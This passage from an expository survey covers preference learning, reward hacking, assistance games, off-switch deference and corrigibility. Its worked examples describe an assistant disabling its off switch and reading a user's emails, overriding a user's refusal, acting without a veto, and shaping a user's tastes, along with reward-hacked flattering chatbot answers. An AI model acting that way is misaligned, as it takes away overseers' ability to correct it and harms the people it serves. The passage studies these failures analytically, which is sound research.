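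In the doughnut shop example, θ is the utility of a doughnut minus that of walking past, and it lies between −1 and 1. The woman's true θ is −1. If temptation acts like a fixed bonus for doughnuts, the two cases work out as follows.

| How often she gives in | D | Bound on the error in θ | Actual error with unlimited data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.0024 | 0.16 | 0.15 |
| 70% | 0.40 | 3.9 | 1.85 |

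A model that leaves out temptation predicts that she gives in 27% of the time. If she actually gives in 30% of the time, the bound is informative and close to the actual error. If she gives in 70% of the time, the bound is useless, because it is at least 2 and no error can exceed 2. The theorem therefore supports improving a model that is already good, but it does not usefully limit the error when the model omits a strong bias.

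Hong and colleagues also bound D for particular biases, but these bounds can be very loose. With five actions, rewards of at most 1 and discount factors of 0.9 and 0.89, the bound on D is about 9. A model could satisfy this bound and still typically assign the person's actions about one eight-thousandth of their true probability.

Their experiments are more encouraging. In three grid worlds, simulated people either underestimated how often they would slip or cared too much about immediate rewards. In the game Lunar Lander, other simulated people misjudged the engines or were still learning to play. In all tests, the error in the inferred reward grew less than proportionally with the error in the model.

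Hong and colleagues then recorded ten people playing the game. The players tended not to allow for gravity and crashed before moving far enough sideways. The researchers trained a program to imitate the players and treated it as the true model of human behavior. As they blended more of this program into the observer's model, the inferred reward became more accurate.

This is good evidence that improving a model usually helps, but the observer had only one number to infer in each test, such as the position of the landing pad, and the blending guaranteed that the model ended up correct. Skalse and Abate object that Hong and colleagues assume a unique best-fitting reward function, which rarely exists. They also object that Hong and colleagues largely leave open when strong log-concavity holds. Hong and colleagues describe a simple navigation task where it does not hold.

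The two pairs of results are compatible if we separate typical errors from guarantees. Skalse and Abate prove that noisy rationality reliably tolerates only one kind of misspecification, in which the person behaves exactly like a noisily rational person with slightly different rewards. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) assumes this kind of error and finds that the loss grows with the square of the mismatch, so halving the mismatch cuts the loss to a quarter. This result doesn't cover the woman at the doughnut shop, because the θ that explains her mornings is 0.85, far from her true θ of −1, and her evenings suggest yet another value.

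An algorithm's output may not show that its model of the person is wrong. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) points out that a wrong choice model still implies a well-defined reward, though that reward may not be the person's own. The paper's error bounds cover how well the algorithm estimates behaviour and values within the model, so more data can tighten the bounds around the wrong reward.

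*Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) proposes learning how to infer rewards from behaviour using tasks where the rewards are known, which avoids having to specify a model of human biases. But if none of those tasks involve temptation, the method has no examples to teach it how to interpret the doughnut purchases.

### Errors that optimisation finds

A model that is wrong about a few cases can do great harm once someone optimises its output. In reward hacking, a chatbot learns to write answers that score highly but aren't good. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes this as decision-making under misspecification. The reward model may predict people's choices well on the training answers, but optimisation changes which answers the chatbot gives.

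*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) represents the learned reward as a weighted sum of an answer's true acceptability and a spurious component. Suppose half of a chatbot's answers are sound, 49% are weak, and 1% are weak but flattering. A sound answer has a learned reward of 0.5, a flattering one 1.5, and any other answer 0. When a sound answer is compared with a weak answer, flattering or not, the reward model scores the sound one higher 98% of the time.

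Training multiplies each answer's probability by exp(r/λ), where r is the answer's reward, then rescales the probabilities to add up to one. A smaller λ means stronger optimisation. With λ = 0.5, the share of sound answers rises from 50% to 66%. With λ = 0.2, it falls to 25%, because most answers are flattering. The reward model improves the answers under mild optimisation but makes them worse under strong optimisation, so we can't judge whether it is safe to use from its accuracy on the original answers alone.

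### Tastes that change

So far, θ has been fixed. Suppose instead that someone's taste for spicy food drifts each week by a random amount with a variance of 0.01. She gives one rating a week, with a noise variance of 4. After 400 ratings, an observer who assumes her taste is fixed and averages them all will report a standard deviation of 0.1. But the average will typically differ from her current taste by about 1.2, because many of the ratings reflect tastes she no longer has.

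The model can account for drift by giving her a separate θ for each week and linking each one to the next. Older ratings then become less informative about her current taste. Even after thousands of ratings, the standard deviation for her current taste stays at about 0.44, the same as an observer would get from 20 ratings of a fixed taste. The observer also has to learn how fast her taste drifts, using the second added level.

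Tastes may also depend on the situation. *Active Learning of Reward Dynamics from Hierarchical Queries* (Basu et al., 2019) models a person as having several modes, each with its own reward function, and a rule for switching between them. A driver might be relaxed until another car cuts in, and then care more about keeping her place. The model needs a set of weights for each mode and additional weights for the switching rule, so the observer has to ask about the driver's choices in each mode and about what makes her switch.

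Choices alone often can't show why a taste seems to have changed. If a woman starts taking more bananas after a month of trying them, she may have discovered that she always liked them, or she may have acquired the taste. Both explanations can fit the same choices, but only the first implies that she would have enjoyed bananas a month ago.

A change in a person's preferences matters even more when the learner causes it. Suppose an assistant can recommend either a novel or short videos each evening for ten evenings. A novel is now worth 1 to the user and an evening of videos is worth 0.5, but after five evenings of videos she would value each further evening of them at 2. By her present tastes, ten novels are worth 10 and ten evenings of videos are worth 5. By her tastes on each evening, the videos are worth 5 × 0.5 + 5 × 2 = 12.5. An assistant that maximises her total satisfaction, judged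 by her tastes at the time, therefore has a reason to change those tastes.

A richer θ can represent this too, by making next week's tastes depend on what the assistant does this week. To estimate the effect, the observer needs to know how her tastes would have developed without the videos, which might take a randomised trial. Even then, the data can't determine whether her old or new tastes should count. The 12.5 also depends on being able to compare a unit of utility before the change with one after it, which raises the problem of a common scale again.

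*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll et al., 2024) compares eight ways of defining what an assistant should do in such cases. It finds that each either allows influence that people may not want or makes the assistant too cautious. Refusing to change anyone's tastes doesn't solve the problem, because some influence is good, such as that of a good teacher.

### When neither option is better

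Noisy rationality also assumes that a person can compare any two options. But a woman choosing between a job near her parents and a more interesting job far away may be unable to say that either is better. If the jobs were equally good, a slightly higher salary for one would decide her choice. She may still be unable to choose with the higher salary, which would mean that the jobs are incomparable rather than equal.

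Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, represent such a person with several utility functions at once. Suppose the job near her parents scores 8 for family life and 3 for work, and the distant job scores 5 and 7. If she may keep more than one option, she keeps both. One rule they consider discards an option only if another is better on every utility. Another keeps each option that is best on at least one utility. With two options, the rules agree unless there are ties, but with three they can differ. If a compromise job scores 6 and 5, the first rule keeps it because neither of the other jobs is better on both utilities. The second rule discards it because it isn't best on either.

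To learn the utilities, the observer records which options she keeps from each set. Benavoli and colleagues give each utility function a Gaussian process prior and then rule out functions that conflict with the choices:

1. If she keeps two options, neither can be better than the other on both utilities.
2. If she rejects an option, it can't beat all the options she kept on either utility.

In one simulation, each option has a number from 1 to 9 and two utilities. Option 6.8 has utilities of 9.47 and 3.05, while option 2.8 has 7.25 and 1.79, so the simulated person keeps only 6.8, which is better on both. Option 5.2 has utilities of 9.1 and 8.88, so when she compares it with 6.8, she keeps both because each is better on one utility. From 100 such choices, the method recovered the general shape of both utility functions. If the person sometimes makes mistakes, the observer can replace the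 strict rules with probabilities.

The vector of utilities is a richer θ, but it takes more data to learn. In a simpler example in *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025), 30 comparisons were enough to learn the shape of a single utility function for the amount of butter in a risotto. The two simulations differ in other ways too, so we can't use them to work out exactly how much more data a second utility requires.

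The larger problem is identifying the utilities from the person's choices. If the choices have no noise, the observer can learn each utility only up to an increasing transformation, which preserves the order of the options but not the gaps between them. Advice about risky choices depends on those gaps, as the umbrella example showed. The observer must also decide how many utilities the person has, and adding more makes it easier to explain almost any set of choices by calling the options incomparable.

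Ignoring incomparability also causes problems. Benavoli and colleagues show that a rational person's choices can look noisy if she must choose between two incomparable options. In their model, she combines her utilities using a weight that varies from one choice to the next. If the weight on family life averages 0.5 and has a standard deviation of about 0.16, she picks the job near her parents about a third of the time. But she always prefers a version of that job that scores 8.2 and 3.2 to the original, because both utilities are higher.

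An observer who assumes noisy rationality with a single β will misread this pattern. The observer infers a small utility gap between the two jobs, because the choices between them vary, and a large gap between the two versions of one job, because those choices are perfectly consistent. The observer therefore concludes that a slight improvement matters more to her than the difference between living near her parents and having interesting work.

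Benavoli and colleagues argue that the data used to train language models have this flaw, because annotators usually have to choose one of two answers. Letting them say that they can't choose would provide evidence about conflicts between values. Some ambiguity would remain, because annotators may also say this when two answers are too similar to tell apart or when they don't want to spend time on the question.

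Once the observer has learned several utilities, averaging over θ gives one average per utility, not a single number. An assistant may then be left with several acceptable options and need the person to choose among them, which matters for whether a machine should defer to her.

Benavoli and colleagues also consider utilities with strict priorities, where any improvement on a higher priority outweighs everything below it. This drops the condition in von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem that rules out such priorities. A robot with a strict priority on not killing anyone could never drive to fetch a coffee, because driving always carries some risk of a fatal accident. Choices are also poor evidence for strict priorities, since a person who values safety a million times more than coffee may never face a choice that distinguishes her from someone who gives safety absolute priority.

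### Preferences as the wrong target

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan et al., 2024) questions whether AI systems should aim to satisfy preferences at all. Benavoli and colleagues mention this challenge but leave the philosophical question open.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that preferences leave out much of what values mean to people. For example, two women may refuse doughnuts equally often, one for her health and the other because she is fasting for religious reasons. A utility function over doughnuts and fruit would be the same for both. If doctors announced that doughnuts were healthy, only the first woman would have a reason to change her mind.

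The model can account for this by describing outcomes in more detail, so that eating a doughnut while fasting is a different outcome from eating one on an ordinary day. θ then includes how much she cares about health and about keeping a fast. But each new distinction adds utilities to learn and leaves fewer choices from which to learn each one. If every doughnut on every day counted as a different outcome, the observer could learn nothing about today's choices from yesterday's without assumptions about what the outcomes have in common. The observer would probably do better to ask the women for their reasons, which requires a model of how people explain themselves.

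A deeper objection is that expected utility theory doesn't determine which preferences are acceptable. A man might consistently want to read his neighbour's medical records, and a perfect estimate of his θ would measure only how much he wants to. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that AI systems should instead follow standards that suit their social roles and that the people affected have agreed on. For example, a hospital receptionist keeps records private because the job requires it, even if the person at the desk would prefer otherwise.

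A defender of preferences could reply that these standards are preferences too, about how hospitals and assistants should behave. This is partly right, and the hierarchical model could treat people's judgements about these standards as evidence and pool them across a population. But the pooled θ would describe how strongly people favour each standard, not whether it is fair or how much say each person should have had in setting it. Adding these questions to θ would require evidence about which answers are correct, and people's choices provide that only if we have already decided whose judgement to trust.

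## Acting for someone whose utility function is uncertain

An assistant with a probability distribution over someone's θ can take the action with the highest average utility under that distribution, ask her a question first, or propose an action and let her accept or refuse it. The best choice depends on what the assistant could still learn and how often she makes mistakes.

### The assistance game

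*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes the problem as a game between a human and a robot. Both players know the prior from which θ is drawn, but only the human sees its value. At each step, both players observe the state s, choose actions a_H and a_R, and receive the same reward, R(s, a_H, a_R; θ). Researchers now usually call this an assistance game.

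In the game, the robot shares the person's reward without copying her desires. If she wants coffee in the morning, the robot is rewarded when she gets it. A robot that adopted her reward function as its own would want coffee for itself.

In one example, a person makes two office supplies and a robot then makes many more. A paperclip is worth θ and a staple 1 − θ, and the robot initially treats all values of θ between 0 and 1 as equally likely. It can make 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Because it will learn nothing more before the game ends, it should act on the average value of θ under its current beliefs, as in Ramachandran and Amir's method. If that average is 0.25, it should make 90 staples, which are worth 67.5 on average, compared with 50 for the mixture.

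Suppose θ is 0.49. If the person considers only her own two items, she makes two staples, worth 1.02, rather than one of each, worth 1. A robot that expects this behaviour infers only that θ is below 0.5 and makes 90 staples, worth 45.9 to her. But if she makes one of each, the robot concludes that θ is 0.5 and makes 50 of each, worth 50, so she loses 0.02 on her own items and gains 4.1 on the robot's.

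People who know that a machine is learning from them have a reason to teach it, and a choice model that ignores this will misread them. In the best pair of strategies for this game, the person makes one of each when θ is between about 0.45 and 0.55, and the robot takes that into account.

### When a question is worth asking

The value of asking a question is the value of the information it yields, calculated as in the two-lunch example, minus any utility lost by asking. Suppose the right fruit is worth 1 to a colleague and the wrong one 0, and an assistant is 70% sure that she prefers bananas to apples. Bringing a banana has an expected utility of 0.7. If she always answers correctly, knowing her answer first raises this to 1, so the answer is worth 0.3.

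If she answers correctly 80% of the time, the question is worth only 0.1. At 70%, it is worth nothing, because an answer of "apple" would only bring the odds back to even, and bringing the apple would be no better than bringing the banana.

If her errors are independent, two such questions are worth 0.084 together. When she answers "apple" both times, the probability that she prefers apples rises to 70%, and the assistant should change its mind. But an assistant that looks only one question ahead would never ask the first.

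### Choosing whom to ask

In *Active Teacher Selection for Reward Learning*, Freedman, Svegliato and colleagues (2026) consider what they call a hidden-utility bandit, where several teachers share one utility function but differ in reliability and price. The name comes from the "multi-armed bandit", in which a gambler chooses between slot machines with unknown payouts. At each step, the agent can either pull an arm, which produces an item at random, or pay a teacher to compare two items. When it pulls an arm, it receives the item's utility but sees only the item. Each teacher follows noisy rationality with their own β.

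In the main example, the agent recommends conferences to a student. The arms are three conferences, the items are three kinds of research paper, and the teachers are three professors.

Freedman and colleagues give two bounds on the number of questions. Let p be the accuracy of the least reliable teacher on the hardest comparison, and κ the permitted chance of failure. (The paper calls κ the confidence, but then more confidence would require fewer questions.) If learning the utilities takes r correct answers, the upper bound is

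r(1 − p)/(pκ).

With r = 20, p = 0.8 and κ = 0.05, the printed bound is 100 questions. The proof counts only wrong answers, so the bound should also include the 20 correct ones, for a total of 120. Even 120 is very cautious, since about 30 questions would produce at least 20 correct answers with 95% probability. If p falls to 0.6, the printed bound rises to 267.

The lower bound is for getting at least one correct answer about every pair of N items:

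[N(N − 1)/2] × ln(κ/p)/ln(1 − p).

For ten items and κ = 0.05, this is about 78 questions when p = 0.8 and 122 when p = 0.6. But an agent can't tell which answers are correct, so one correct answer per pair usually won't be enough.

Noise can also be useful, because a teacher's error rate reveals the size of a utility gap. A perfectly reliable professor always prefers a paper worth 8 to one worth 2, and would do the same if the first were worth 6, so those choices don't show how large the gap is. Freedman and colleagues therefore suggest that it can be better to ask the middle professor in their example, with β = 0.01, than the best, with β = 50.

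This is true in principle, but a professor with β = 0.01 chooses almost at random. He would pick the better paper 51.5% of the time in the first case and 51.0% in the second, and the agent would need about 40,000 answers to tell the two cases apart. With β = 0.5, he would pick it 95% and 88% of the time, and the agent would need fewer than a hundred answers.

Freedman and colleagues' algorithm plans several steps ahead and treats asking each professor a question as another possible action. Over 1,000 steps, it earned more than algorithms that asked questions for a fixed period and then stopped, but those algorithms could ask only the professor with β = 0.01. In a fairer comparison, it also earned more than a version of itself that couldn't choose which professor answered. That version usually failed to identify the best conference.

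Asking can also cost more than it earns. In a simulated vaccine trial, the teachers were Covid tests of varying price and accuracy. A strategy that chose treatments at random and never paid for a test earned slightly more than the algorithm, although it never identified the best vaccine.

### The off switch

An assistant can also propose an action and let the person veto it. In *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016), a robot can act at once, switch itself off, or announce its plan and wait while the human decides whether to switch it off. Being off has a utility of 0.

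Suppose an agent's action is worth +1 to the person it acts for with probability 0.6 and −1 otherwise. Acting at once is worth 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 on average. If she never makes mistakes, she allows the action when it is good and stops it when it is bad, so deferring to her is worth 0.6. If she errs with probability ε, deferring is worth 0.6(1 − ε) − 0.4ε = 0.6 − ε, which is better than acting at once when ε is below 0.4.

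| Robot's confidence that the action is good | Value of acting | Value of deferring | Deferring is better if ε is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.20 | 0.60 − ε | 40% |
| 90% | 0.80 | 0.90 − ε | 10% |
| 99% | 0.98 | 0.99 − ε | 1% |

In each row, the robot should defer if the human is less likely than the robot to be wrong. Her veto is useful only because it depends on what is good for her. If she pressed the switch at random half the time, deferring at 60% confidence would be worth 0.1, which is less than acting would be worth.

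Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that if a human never errs, deferring to her is at least as good as the alternatives, and strictly better if the robot thinks its proposed action could be either good or bad. But a robot that is certain of her utility will defer only if she is perfectly rational. As an example, they say that a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool should not offer the toddler an off switch.

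Exaggerating a robot's doubts can make it more deferential but leave the person it serves worse off. Suppose a robot is right 99% of the time, but its designers make it believe that it is right only 60% of the time. It will then defer to someone who errs 10% of the time, and she will get 0.89 on average instead of 0.98. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also find that this loss grows when the robot has more actions to choose from.

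Benavoli and colleagues reach a similar result for a robot that learns a person's utilities from her comparisons. If she sometimes errs, the robot will remain under her supervision only if it represents its uncertainty about her utilities instead of relying on a single best estimate. Forcing her to choose between incomparable options adds another risk. For example, the robot could mistake her difficulty in choosing between two jobs for carelessness, and so have less reason to leave the decision to her.

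### Fully updated deference

As an assistant learns more about a person's preferences, that person's veto becomes less useful to it. Once it has learned all it can from people, its remaining uncertainty gives it no reason to let them correct it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI safety researcher, calls this the problem of fully updated deference.

The assistant may stop deferring even sooner if it has another way to learn. Suppose it is 60% confident in its plan and she errs 10% of the time, so deferring is worth 0.5. If it instead disabled the switch and read her old emails, it would judge the plan correctly 95% of the time. This is worth 0.6 × 0.95 − 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.55, so it should do that. Whatever it concludes from the emails, asking her afterwards would make the expected result worse. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation that the human's decision is the only source of information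 about her utility in their model.

A population prior can lead an assistant to act for a new user without consulting her. Suppose 99% of earlier users wanted their groceries reordered automatically, and the assistant expects a new user to choose wrongly 5% of the time when offered a veto. If a wanted order counts as 1, an unwanted order as −1 and no order as 0, reordering at once has an expected value of 0.98, and offering a veto has an expected value of 0.94. The assistant therefore reorders at once, and one new user in a hundred will get groceries she doesn't want, with no chance to refuse them.

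Lasting uncertainty about a person's preferences makes consulting her useful only if her decision can reduce that uncertainty. An assistant could remain unsure forever whether she is rational with reward R or anti-rational with reward −R, because both would lead her to the same decisions, and consulting her would never help it decide.

If an assistant is right 99% of the time and the person it acts for is right 95% of the time, she does better by her own standards when it ignores her. That is a good reason for it to stop deferring if the 99% is accurate, but an assistant with a wrong model of her may be just as confident.

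### Corrections that a wrong model explains away

Suppose an assistant has watched the woman at the doughnut shop for ten mornings and, like the observer whose model left out temptation, is 98% sure that she wants doughnuts. It offers to order her one for the next day, and she refuses. Because it expects her to err 27% of the time, it concludes that the refusal was probably a mistake. Its confidence that she wants doughnuts falls only to 95%, so it calculates that it should order one anyway.

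Ryan Carey raised a related objection in 2018, arguing that an assistant's incentive to obey shutdown instructions can disappear if programmers make mistakes in its model of human rewards. Carey therefore favoured looking for systems that would obey even if much of that model was wrong.

One reply is to keep the range of hypotheses broad. The table shows how many refusals in a row the assistant needs before it thinks she probably wants to avoid doughnuts. It assumes that temptation has the same 5% prior as before and doesn't affect her decisions away from the shop.

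| Hypotheses | After 10 mornings at the shop | After 100 mornings |
|---|---|---|
| She wants doughnuts, or wants to avoid them | 5 refusals | 41 refusals |
| The same, plus wanting to avoid them but being tempted | 3 refusals | 3 refusals |

With the narrow model, the assistant becomes harder to correct the more it watches her. With the broader one, watching her for more mornings makes almost no difference, because temptation explains her behaviour about as well as a liking for doughnuts does. This is a strong argument for including hypotheses like temptation, although, as with the smoker's addiction, somebody has to think of them first.

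An assistant can also treat corrections as deliberate signals. In *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026) study a person and a robot who take turns adding blocks to a two-block tower. They could build shape A, which needs two more blocks at the side, or shape B, which needs one at the side and one on top. The person wants A, but the robot assigns 80% probability to her wanting B.

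She wants shape A and puts a block at the side. Someone who wanted shape B would make the same move half the time, so a robot that takes her move at face value is still 67% sure she wants B, and it finishes B by adding a block on top. If she had put her block on top, the robot would have finished B by adding one at the side. If the robot starts out more than two-thirds sure that she wants B, she can't get A with either move.

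Lazarski and Fernández Fisac's robot reasons that someone who wanted B could have made this clear, without any loss, by putting her block on top, so it takes a block at the side as a signal for A, however sure of B it was before. But someone who wants B may put a block at the side without thinking about signals, and the robot will then build the wrong shape. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac argue that their method still gives people more control, because people can now get the robot to build any of the shapes.

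Benavoli and colleagues propose giving shutdown instructions strict priority over all other tasks, so that no amount of confidence about doughnuts could outweigh an instruction to shut down. This answers both objections more directly than extra uncertainty does. But they admit that such a rule is hard to learn from preference data, so designers would probably have to build it in. Designers would also have to decide how the robot should treat tiny risks of missing an instruction, or it could be left unable to act, like the robot that could never drive to fetch coffee.

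### Larger assistance games

Most early experiments used small grids with at most about ten possible goals. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) built an assistance game in a version of Minecraft, a video game in which players build with blocks. The player knows which house she wants to build, but the assistant doesn't, and there are more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals. Placing or removing a block correctly earns 1 point, and doing so incorrectly loses 1.

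They first tried PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. Early in training, most blocks the assistant placed were wrong, so it learned to do almost nothing. Their own algorithm, AssistanceZero, separates working out the goal from deciding what to do. A neural network predicts which block belongs in each position and what the player will do next, and the algorithm uses these predictions to plan ahead during training.

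The table shows results with two simulated players. The first imitates human players, and the second also plans ahead.

| Simulated player | Assistant | House completed | Player's building actions | Built by assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | None | 70.8% | 200 | – |
| Imitation | Best version of PPO | 74.1% | 191 | 7.2% |
| Imitation | AssistanceZero | 79.8% | 158 | 27.0% |
| Imitation and planning | None | 90.0% | 245 | – |
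| Imitation and planning | Trained to predict players | 89.8% | 240 | 2.3% |
| Imitation and planning | Also trained to copy an expert assistant | 90.4% | 241 | 2.9% |
| Imitation and planning | AssistanceZero | 92.6% | 179 | 26.0% |

Real players also needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than on their own. They rated its helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for the assistant trained to copy an expert and 4.0 for an expert human. When they removed one or two wrong blocks, AssistanceZero often removed the others, which impressed them.

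The choice model mattered here too. Laidlaw and colleagues trained one simulated player to approximate noisy rationality. It finished 96% of a house in five minutes, while real people finished 42%. It also predicted their actions very badly. The player that combined imitation with planning finished 44% and predicted people's actions much better, although it had learned from only 18 sessions with five people.

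These results show that an assistant can act well when it is uncertain which of an enormous number of possible goals a person has. But the test houses came from the same collection as the training houses, and every goal was an arrangement of blocks. An assistant dealing with human values would have no guarantee that its hypotheses included the person's true values.

*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) applies the same framework to language models. Its assistant, REVOIR, lists several guesses about what the user wants and gives each a weight. It then predicts how the user might answer a question and how the answer would change its next action, and asks only if the expected improvement is worth the burden of asking.

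In simulated cooking tasks where each user had hidden preferences, such as non-dairy milk, REVOIR satisfied 56% of new users' preferences, compared with 44% for a model fine-tuned to ask questions, and it asked about a fifth as many questions as that model. It also did about six points better than an assistant that always asked. In a separate test on ambiguous questions, REVOIR asked for less clarification when users could correct its answers afterwards. Ordinary reasoning models tended to ask for less clarification when they were set to reason for longer.

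Language models simulated all the users. REVOIR also looks only one question ahead, so it could miss cases like the two fruit questions, where the first is worth asking only because of the second.

No efficient algorithm is likely to play every assistance game nearly perfectly. With ten possible preferences and ten actions for each player, there are 10²⁰ pairs of strategies. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) gives the first efficient algorithms with guarantees for a repeated version of the game. Over many rounds, the players earn at least about 63% (1 − 1/e) of what the best fixed pair of strategies would have earned. The paper also proves that no efficient algorithm can guarantee a larger share, unless a widely believed conjecture in complexity theory is false.

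Their guarantee allows the person's preferences to change from round to round, but not in response to what the assistant does, so it doesn't cover the assistant that gave its user a taste for short videos.

Some researchers avoid inferring goals altogether. *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (2025) trains a coding assistant to write only the parts of a program that are easy to predict and leave the important decisions to the programmer. This makes the assistant less likely to act on a wrong guess about what she wants, but it may also limit how much it can help. One of the weaker Minecraft assistants similarly acted only when it was confident of the player's next move, and it built about 2% of the house.
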